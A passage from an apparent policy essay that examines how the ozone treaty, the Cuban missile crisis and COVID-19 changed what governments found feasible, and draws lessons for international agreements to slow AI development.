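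DuPont knew of candidate substitutes before the treaty, but commercial ones came largely because of it. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives went to a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. The telephone company AT&T, working with a small Florida firm, announced a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit. Electronics firms also found methods that needed no solvent, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result. An estimate made in 1985 from the products then on sale would have overstated the cost of a phase-out.

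### The American cost-benefit estimates

The American negotiating position nearly collapsed in the spring of 1987. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, led a group of officials who questioned the science and opposed the second cut of 30%. Some of the treaty's opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule hurt their cause.

Declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped shift the debate towards regulation in May. Its economists had been sceptical of regulation, but they estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits about 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700 deaths and also appeared worthwhile. They left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts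 and all benefits unrelated to health. The estimate depended on uncertain forecasts of ozone loss, but the benefits of the freeze and 20% cut were so much larger than the costs that the forecasts could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

The estimate helped defend a position the government had already adopted in November 1986, but the outcome was uncertain until late June. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. Within a week he had approved every option the State Department and the EPA supported. Benedick credited Shultz's personal intervention. The Archive adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives by then, and some scholars point out that doctors had removed skin cancers from Reagan himself. A forecaster in May 1987 could not have known how these factors would combine.

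In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates of $325 billion in American costs and $12 billion in benefits. He concluded that the United States led on Montreal and rejected Kyoto largely because of what each treaty offered Americans.

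The contrast is real, but the Kyoto figures come from a single economic model and depend heavily on how much weight it gives to distant harm. Costs and benefits also don't fully explain Montreal. Europeans were at risk of skin cancer too, yet the European Community opposed deep cuts for most of the talks. Benedick recalled that its position rested largely on data from a few companies, and that his delegation once came across an official instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. The case for a treaty had been strong for some time before governments acted on it. Maxwell and Briscoe draw a different contrast with climate policy. A handful of producers expected to gain from ozone regulation, while its costs were spread thinly across many users. For climate change, Maxwell and Briscoe expected the costs of prevention to be concentrated and the benefits widely spread.

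### A treaty that governments could tighten

In 1987 the negotiators could leave open how far the cuts would eventually go. Reagan's instructions, published by the National Security Archive, called for a second cut that would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voted to reverse it. The final treaty kept the automatic second cut. It also let a large majority speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list without new ratifications, and it created expert panels to review the science and the available technology. Parson regards the technical panels as essential to the later phase-outs, because engineers from industry sat on them and kept finding that companies could move faster than governments had assumed.

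The parties agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so that no country could stay out and take over the market. The trade rules also partly addressed the problem of checking compliance. An American draft among the State Department papers dismissed routine inspections as expensive and probably ineffective, but argued that trade rules would at least keep CFCs from undeclared plants off the world market. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that once enough countries had joined, the trade restrictions made the rest better off joining too.

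Poorer countries still had little reason to accept the cost. "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," an Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks. The Montreal text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but their use of the chemicals was growing quickly, and they could have undone the treaty by refusing to join. At London in 1990, the industrial countries set up the Multilateral Fund to pay for developing countries' transition, with an initial budget of up to $240 million over three years. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has since ratified it.

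The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 found that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. It projected that, under current policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. There have been violations, including one that *Popular Science* reported in *The ozone hole is both an environmental success story*. Monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of the banned gas CFC-11, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the source was public. Because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, the treaty has slowed global warming as well. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit it with delaying climate tipping points.

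### How much was crisis and how much was preparation?

When the British paper appeared, the theory was eleven years old, the United States had banned most aerosol uses, a lawsuit was pressing the EPA to go further, and an international scientific assessment was under way. Chemists knew of possible substitutes, and governments had agreed to negotiate. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal was already available when the problem appeared. This preparation probably explains why there was a protocol by the late 1980s. Without the hole, the protocol might well have been limited to the freeze and 20% cut that Japan, the Soviet Union and the European Commission preferred.

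The ozone hole had more influence on what came after the Montreal treaty. It had helped to raise the pressure on American officials and companies in 1986, and once scientists had explained it, governments could justify a complete ban. In three years they went from agreeing to a 50% cut to agreeing to a full phase-out, and Benedick said that none of the negotiators at Montreal could have dreamed of such speed. But in 1990 they were amending an existing treaty. If they had still been arguing about aerosols when the proof arrived, they would first have had to negotiate the text and the trade rules and set up the panels.

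The ozone case is relevant to the claim that risky AI is necessary because it shows that an accurate description of today's politics can be a poor forecast even two or three years ahead. A chemical executive who called strong limits infeasible in 1985 would have been right about that year. But the executive's own lobbying was one of the obstacles, and the largest producer dropped its opposition in 1986.

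The CFC ban was also an unusually favourable case. A few companies made most of the CFCs and could expect to earn more from the replacements, and the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. In an AI slowdown, the leading developers would have no obvious replacement product to sell, and a country that slows down alone may fear falling behind its rivals. The size of the shift between 1985 and 1990 is therefore evidence that feasibility estimates can be badly wrong, but it is weaker evidence that an estimate for AI is wrong by a similar amount.

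## What did the Cuban missile crisis make possible in arms control?

An AI slowdown would need agreement between military rivals, so the Cuban missile crisis is a closer comparison than the ozone treaty. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Over thirteen days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than they ever had. The crisis ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Years of earlier talks had produced no limit on nuclear weapons, but within ten months of the crisis the two sides had signed two agreements.

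### The hotline

During the crisis, President John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through slow diplomatic channels, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what contradictory letters from Moscow meant. On 20 June 1963, just under eight months after the crisis ended, the two governments made their first agreement in response to it, to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals that became known as the hotline.

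According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), someone had proposed a hotline without success as early as 1958, but after Cuba "suddenly the proposal was both appealing and feasible." The Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* adds that both governments had proposed better communications between leaders in 1962, the Americans in April and the Soviets in July. They could not agree on a hotline then because each had put the idea inside a draft treaty on general disarmament that had no prospect of success, and the Soviets would not separate it from the rest of their programme. In December 1962, after the crisis, the United States offered it again among several measures that governments could adopt one at a time, and the Soviets accepted.

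The hotline required few concessions, since neither side gave up weapons or admitted inspectors. Its usefulness was limited because leaders could send threats over it as easily as reassurance. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the Americans used it to explain the movements of their fleet, while the Soviet premier used it to warn of a possible clash. The hotline was still working in 2020, when Miller wrote.

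### Test-ban talks before the crisis

Fear of radioactive fallout had put a nuclear test ban on the agenda long before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The Soviet Union proposed a test ban the following year, but tied it to the closure of all foreign military bases, which the United States would not have accepted.

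In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. That autumn the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The moratorium lasted almost three years.

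Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, show from declassified American records that negotiators came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. The negotiators had agreed to ban all tests except small underground ones, which they would suspend for a period. They left the length of that period and the number of inspections to be settled at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. The U-2 crisis made an agreement less feasible, unlike the Cuban missile crisis two years later.

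The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

Western governments had meanwhile looked for a smaller agreement. They proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959 and again in September 1961, and Khrushchev refused both times because he wanted a complete ban. In November 1961 the Soviets offered to ban tests in the air, under water and in space, but only if underground tests also stopped indefinitely, without inspections. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one for a complete ban with inspections and one covering only the air, the sea and space. The Soviets quickly rejected both, less than two months before the missile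 crisis began.

### From the crisis to the treaty

When the crisis ended, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote to each other about renewing their efforts on arms control. In December Khrushchev, who had refused all inspections, offered to accept two or three a year. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already indicated this would be enough, but Dean insisted he had suggested eight to ten. Talks in New York in January 1963 broke down over the number.

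Six months after the crisis, the two sides seemed little closer to a test ban. In March, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection. American conservatives attacked their government's terms as too weak, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring. An observer then could reasonably have concluded that the crisis had changed very little.

Secret letters between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, kept the talks going. On 10 June 1963, in *American University Commencement*, Kennedy (1963) announced new negotiations in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. He said that too many people thought peace impossible, and called this "a dangerous, defeatist belief" because it led to the conclusion that war was inevitable. Khrushchev praised the speech as the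 best by any American president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he said publicly that he would accept a test ban limited to the air, the sea and space.

The Moscow talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators had a treaty by 25 July. They worked quickly because most of the text already existed. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account, the Soviets accepted the Western draft of August 1962 except for a clause that allowed peaceful nuclear explosions and one that set out how a country could withdraw. The Americans gave up the first, and the Soviets accepted a version of the second. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19. Nine months after the crisis, the Soviet government had accepted nearly the same terms that it rejected two months before the crisis.

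The crisis seems to have been one of several causes of this change. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that Kennedy came out of it "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). The letters between the leaders also suggest that fear of another such confrontation brought them back to the talks. But Khrushchev had other reasons too. The Soviet Union was falling out with China, which was building its own bomb, and Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate the Chinese. The CIA thought he also hoped for calmer relations in Europe so that he could cut defence spending at home. The two countries had together carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, which probably made a halt easier for their militaries to accept.

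The crisis probably explains why the two leaders tried again so soon and with so much personal involvement. It doesn't explain why Khrushchev gave way in July rather than January, and the quarrel with China is a more likely reason for that.

### Why a complete ban stayed out of reach

The partial ban needed no inspectors because each country could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space with its own instruments. Seismometers could pick up underground tests, but experts could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted to send teams to examine a sample of the unidentified tremors. It originally proposed inspecting a fifth of them, which came to about 20 visits a year.

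The two sides' offers on yearly inspections in the Soviet Union changed as follows:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | None, by the end of the year |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Number left open | None |

In early 1963 Kennedy had privately authorised his officials to settle for five inspections. That left a gap of only two or three, but Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented a treaty even if negotiators had closed it. The two sides had not agreed how inspections would work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, opposed a complete ban, and their testimony could have led the Senate to reject it.

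A technical mistake had made the dispute worse. In late 1958 US Air Force analysts concluded from new test data that there were many more earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Geneva experts had assumed, so a ban would need more inspections. Their estimate of the number of small Soviet earthquakes was much too high, but the work was so secret that no one discovered the error for several years. The Soviets had refused to discuss the new data and called them a diversion.

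Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, with some reason, because President Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get observers into a closed country. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Because he thought Soviet security depended on secrecy, a few more concessions on numbers would not have removed his objection to verification.

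### What happened to underground testing

Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' support for the partial ban by promising to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve the monitoring of other countries. The treaty left the arms race largely intact. Underground testing went on for three more decades, and some of the explosions leaked radioactive material across borders. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

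Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened the campaign for a complete ban, because it removed the fallout that had alarmed the public most. Enthusiasts for policy windows tend to overlook that governments can use one to reach a partial agreement on the most visible part of a problem, and then face less pressure to deal with the rest. Reducing fallout still mattered, since one American government study estimated that fallout from tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

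The United States began a moratorium on all tests in 1992, and the five main nuclear powers signed a complete ban in 1996. The ban has not come into force. The United States and China have never ratified it, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I

The Option Space describes the hotline and the test ban as "scaffolding" for two later agreements. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements of 1972 (SALT I) put the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles. The events did happen in that order, but the causal link weakens with each step.

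Some evidence links the crisis to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 1962, within weeks of the crisis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk began to sound out American allies about a ban on transferring nuclear weapons, and the Office of the Historian traces the 1968 treaty to this initiative. But the United Nations had already called for such an agreement in 1961, and Rusk had discussed the danger with the Soviet ambassador in August 1962. When Harriman raised the subject in Moscow in July 1963, the Soviets showed no interest. They feared that an American plan for a nuclear fleet shared by NATO allies would give West Germany access to the bomb. Serious progress came only after the Americans dropped that plan in the mid-1960s.

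SALT I owed much more to conditions that arose after 1962. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so an agreement would not lock either side into a large disadvantage. Each side could also count the other's missile launchers by satellite, which avoided the dispute over inspectors. The crisis may even have delayed the agreement at first, since many historians think the retreat from Cuba made Soviet leaders more determined to build missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 postponed the start of the talks by more than a year. The final agreements restricted missile defences and froze the number of launchers, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

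### The Baruch Plan

The size of a shock does not determine what becomes feasible. The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were a greater shock than the Cuban crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, but they did not lead to more arms control. Many scientists and officials concluded from the bombings that only international control could prevent a nuclear war. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to propose a system of control, and in June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors. The plan drew on an earlier report in which American officials and scientists, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspectors could not police national programmes because peaceful and military work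 were too similar.

The plan failed for several connected reasons, the most basic of which was the order of the steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme under the American schedule while the United States still had the bomb, and the Americans would have lost their advantage under the Soviet one before they could check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

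Verification would have required the Soviet Union, one of the most secretive states in the world, to let foreigners survey its territory for uranium and run plants there. Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviets were usually outvoted in the United Nations and saw the veto as their protection, so they took this as an attempt to let an American-led majority decide when to punish them.

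Neither government trusted the other enough to take the risk. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the talks were under way. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

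Some historians blame Baruch for adding the terms on the veto and punishment. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan that kept him from having a bomb. The second view seems more likely to be right, because Stalin committed early to building one, though gentler terms would at least have tested that view.

### What a crisis can unlock between armed rivals

Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis had different effects on the rivals. Hiroshima gave Stalin a reason to get nuclear weapons, because it showed him what the United States could do to a country without them. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev came close to a war that neither wanted, and each could see that the other wanted to avoid it.

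The 1963 agreements also required far less than the Baruch Plan. Both sides could stop atmospheric tests at the same moment, so neither had to go first. Each could watch from its own territory for violations and withdraw if the other cheated. The agreements created no international authority, so the two sides did not have to agree on who could veto its decisions.

We can't tell from two cases with different leaders which of these differences mattered most. But the complete test ban is a useful comparison, because the same leaders considered it in the same months after the crisis. It failed, and the main obstacle was again the need to admit foreign inspectors. This suggests that a severe scare can make rivals willing to cooperate where they can check on each other from a distance, but still unwilling to open up their most secret work.

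For AI, this makes a crisis hotline between the United States and China a much more likely result of a scare than a treaty limiting computing power. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its computers are doing. Estimates of p₁, the chance of agreement once political constraints have shifted, should therefore be lower for a treaty that needs inspectors inside AI laboratories than for one that governments can verify from outside. Better verification could raise that chance, as satellites did for missile limits, and governments can fund research on it before any crisis.

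### How the limits disappeared

American and Soviet leaders eventually accepted the inspections that Khrushchev had refused. A 1987 treaty abolished their medium-range land-based missiles and allowed each side to station inspectors at a missile plant in the other's country. A 1991 treaty, known as START, then cut long-range weapons. These agreements came after Gorbachev changed Soviet policy and would have seemed unrealistic in 1963.

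Most of these agreements have since collapsed. The United States left the SALT-era treaty on missile defence in 2002 and the medium-range missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. In 2023 Russia withdrew from the 1990 treaty on tanks and artillery in Europe, and the NATO members then suspended it.

New START, a 2010 treaty, was the last to end. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and provided for up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation after invading Ukraine, which *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes as an attempt to discourage American aid to the Ukrainians. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said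 this sounded like a good idea, but according to FAS's *The Aftermath* he apparently did not answer the proposal before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Trump called that day for a new and better treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) pointed out that no negotiations were under way and that the two arsenals had no binding limits for the first time in decades. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. The American government now wants to include China, which makes an agreement harder to reach. The old treaties were between two roughly equal powers, but China has far fewer warheads and is adding to them quickly.

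The hotline, the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all lasted longer than the limits on missiles. Anyone relying on a future treaty to slow AI therefore needs to estimate how long it would last as well as whether governments would sign it. If, to use invented figures, a crisis gave a treaty a 50% chance of adoption and an adopted treaty had a 50% chance of surviving for twenty years, the chance of twenty years' protection would be 25%. But a treaty that collapsed after ten years would still provide ten more years for research on how to build AI safely.

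## What did COVID-19 make feasible, and what stayed out of reach?

Better pandemic defence is one of the less risky alternatives that defenders of the necessity claim dismiss as infeasible, so COVID-19 tests premise 3 more directly than the ozone hole or the missile crisis. The disease reached nearly every country in early 2020, and the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within weeks, governments did things that many of their planners had ruled out, and companies produced vaccines faster than ever before. Attempts to share the vaccines and agree on rules for the next pandemic were much less successful.

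### Orders to stay at home

China closed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Italy told its whole population to stay at home from 10 March, and Spain, France and Britain did the same within two weeks. India, with nearly 1.4 billion people, followed on 25 March. By early April the news agency AFP counted 3.9 billion people, about half of humanity, whose governments had ordered or asked them to stay at home.

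Few experts had expected large-scale quarantine. In 2006 Thomas Inglesby and three other American specialists, one of whom had led the eradication of smallpox, wrote that planners should drop it "from serious consideration" because its consequences were so extreme. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy called trying to halt a new influenza virus a waste of resources. WHO guidelines of 2019 advised against quarantining people exposed to influenza under any circumstances, partly because it would be so difficult.

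These plans were for influenza, which spreads faster than COVID-19 did at first and leaves less time for quarantine to work. So the planners were judging whether such measures would help as well as whether the public would accept them. American guidance from 2007 did provide for closing schools for up to twelve weeks in a severe pandemic. But some of the doubt was plainly political. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, told *The Times* in December 2020 that he and his colleagues had thought Europe could not "get away with" a Chinese-style lockdown. "And then Italy did it," he said. "And we realised we could."

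Research on how the measures spread supports him. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found that what other countries had done strongly influenced when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, imposed lockdowns and closed schools. In Kuran's terms, each government had a threshold, and Italy's decision pushed several past theirs. Of the 20 European countries with good enough data to be included in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, all but Sweden issued stay-at-home orders that spring. A survey of European health ministries in February would have badly underestimated how many countries would do so, because each country's decision depended on what the others did.

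*Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) compared 173 countries and found that democracies adopted milder measures than other countries and took longer to adopt them. Richer countries moved faster than poorer ones.

Lockdowns had political advantages that a treaty lacks. Most governments already had emergency powers and could act alone, and people generally expected the measures to be temporary. The fact that lockdowns were feasible also doesn't show that they were wise. *Effect of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and the Implications for Human Rights* describes even democratic governments as ordering nationwide lockdowns on limited evidence that they would work.

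The willingness did not last. Most governments had lifted their restrictions by 2022, and China gave up its strict controls that December after protests. In the United States, at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening the powers of public-health authorities by September 2021, according to the news service KHN. An American governor may therefore find a stay-at-home order harder to impose in the next pandemic than in March 2020, even if the disease is worse.

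### A vaccine in 326 days

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it 65 days after the sequence was published. Large final-stage trials of both the Moderna vaccine and a rival from Pfizer and BioNTech began 198 days after publication, and Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after publication. Russia had approved its own vaccine in August, before any large trial of it. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

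Companies normally wait for trial results before they build the capacity to make a vaccine, because most candidates fail. In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, which paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would bear most of the loss. To reduce that risk, it backed six main candidates made by three different methods. By late 2020 it had committed about $18 billion, a small sum next to the pandemic's economic damage, which the International Monetary Fund put at more than $12 trillion worldwide through 2024. The government could therefore afford to lose money on failures to save a few months.

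Some of the money went on vaccines that Americans never used. The US regulator had authorised three of the six candidates by the end of February 2021, and it never authorised two of the others. The programme also missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Manufacturers had released 63.7 million by the end of that month, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Warp Speed deserves only part of the credit for the fastest vaccine. Pfizer took no US government money for development, although it had a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses if the regulator authorised them. The German government supported its partner, BioNTech.

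The speed also depended on much older research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that the body would react less strongly against it. After another coronavirus, MERS, appeared in 2012, researchers at the NIH and several universities worked out how to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Moderna and the NIH had been planning a practice run of rapid vaccine development against a different virus. A forecaster who relied on the mumps record would have missed how much of the work was already done. Money alone would not have been enough, as forty years of well-funded research have still not produced a vaccine against HIV.

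### COVAX and the scramble for doses

In 2020 the WHO and its partners, including the vaccine alliance Gavi, set up COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for the whole world. Rich countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries. By pooling orders, COVAX would spread the risk of any one vaccine failing, much as Warp Speed did for the United States. It planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for the 20% of each country's population at greatest risk.

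Rich governments preferred to sign their own contracts with manufacturers, and did so earlier. Researchers at Duke University found that high-income countries, with 16% of the world's people, had bought about 60% of the vaccine doses on order by early 2021. That January, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses in total, while at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million.

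Export controls made matters worse. By April 2020 the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly of masks, medicines and other medical goods. The European Union began to control vaccine exports in January 2021, and Italy soon blocked a shipment to Australia. The most damaging decision came in March 2021, when India, at the start of a severe wave of infections, stopped most vaccine exports until the autumn. COVAX relied heavily on an Indian manufacturer.

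COVAX delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it reached less than half its target for 2021. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines had saved 14 to 20 million lives in their first year. They also estimated that vaccines would have prevented about 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every country had reached COVAX's 20% vaccination target. COVAX closed at the end of 2023, having delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

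In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House review of past crises, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) call the global response to COVID-19 "disjointed." That seems fair, though COVAX delivered more vaccine to poor countries than any earlier emergency programme. It failed where governments had to put foreigners ahead of their own voters while vaccine was scarce. The pandemic made that harder, because governments that would readily share vaccine in a normal year faced intense pressure to keep it.

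### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021 the WHO's members set up a body to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024. According to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025), negotiators completed the text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds. A committee approved it on 19 May by 124 votes to none, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Italy, Iran and Poland. The United States did not take part in the vote. The full assembly adopted the agreement the next day, more than five years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

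The Pandemic Agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. In one of its most concrete commitments, participating companies would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic (PAHO, *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). Governments left the system for doing this to a separate annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the WHO's assembly adopts that annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and as of November 2026 it has none.

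The dispute is about what countries should get in return for sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. African governments insist that access to pathogens must come with a share of the benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their "federated model," in which samples and data would stay with countries or regional bodies, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want companies and researchers to be able to use the sequences anonymously, which it says would make benefit-sharing unworkable because nobody could tell who owed what.

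Both sides of the dispute over sharing pathogen data and samples can cite COVID-19. Moderna could design its vaccine in two days because Chinese and Australian scientists had put the sequence online for anyone to use. But poorer countries waited a year or more for vaccines while richer ones vaccinated most of their adults. The dispute began before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers promise the WHO a share of their output in an influenza pandemic, so such a bargain is possible, at least for influenza.

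The annex missed its deadline of May 2026. In September, one of the accord's architects warned of the dangers of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). But *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush when the stakes were so high. The ninth meeting ended on 13 November without a final text, though negotiators said they had made significant progress. They will hold three more sessions in early 2027 and aim to finish before the WHO assembly in May, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026).

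The United States will not be there as a member, because it left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The Indian Express' *US officially exits World Health Organization* (2026) reports that the country has no plans to rejoin or to attend as an observer. American officials criticised the WHO's handling of COVID-19 in particular. They prefer bilateral health agreements, which WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* says the State Department signed with dozens of countries in December 2025. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 153 to 3 for a non-binding declaration welcoming the Pandemic Agreement. allAfrica reports that the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against it, and that Argentina had also left the WHO that year.

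### Why SARS produced binding rules sooner

SARS, a related coronavirus disease, appeared in southern China in late 2002 and killed 774 people before the WHO declared it contained in July 2003. COVID-19 killed nearly 20,000 times as many people in its first two years, yet SARS led to binding international rules in about half the time.

The International Health Regulations set out how countries must report outbreaks. In 2002 they covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS and did not do so until February 2003. WHO members had agreed in 1995 that the regulations needed revision, but after eight years they had little more than drafts and a failed trial of a new reporting system. After SARS they set a deadline and adopted the new regulations in May 2005, 26 months after the WHO's global alert. Countries now had 24 hours after assessing an event to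 report it if it might become an international emergency, and the WHO could act on unofficial reports.

As with the ozone treaty, earlier preparation gave governments something to adopt. The new rules also required little that was scarce, since reporting an outbreak takes far fewer resources than giving away vaccine. And unlike a treaty, the regulations bind every WHO member that does not opt out in time.

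Governments used this easier route after COVID-19 too. In June 2024, more than four years after the WHO declared the emergency, they amended the regulations to add a higher alert level, called a "pandemic emergency", and new commitments on access to health products and finance. Apart from a procedural change in 2022, these were the first binding rules to come out of the pandemic. They took effect in September 2025. The United States had proposed the first changes in January 2022, but rejected the final amendments in July 2025 under a different president.

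Many countries did not carry out the rules they had adopted. The 2005 regulations required every country to build up its capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks, with a first deadline of 2012. By late 2014, only 64 of 196 countries said they had done so. Research suffered as well. The American scientist Peter Hotez told Congress in March 2020 that his team had developed a SARS vaccine several years earlier but could not find money for human trials because interest in coronaviruses had faded.

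Some of the countries hit hardest by past outbreaks did retain the lessons. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could authorise new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 confirmed cases.

### What lasted and what lapsed

By late 2026 the responses to COVID-19 had fared very differently:

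| Response | At its height | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home orders | 3.9 billion people, April 2020 | Lifted; many US states had weakened health authorities' powers |
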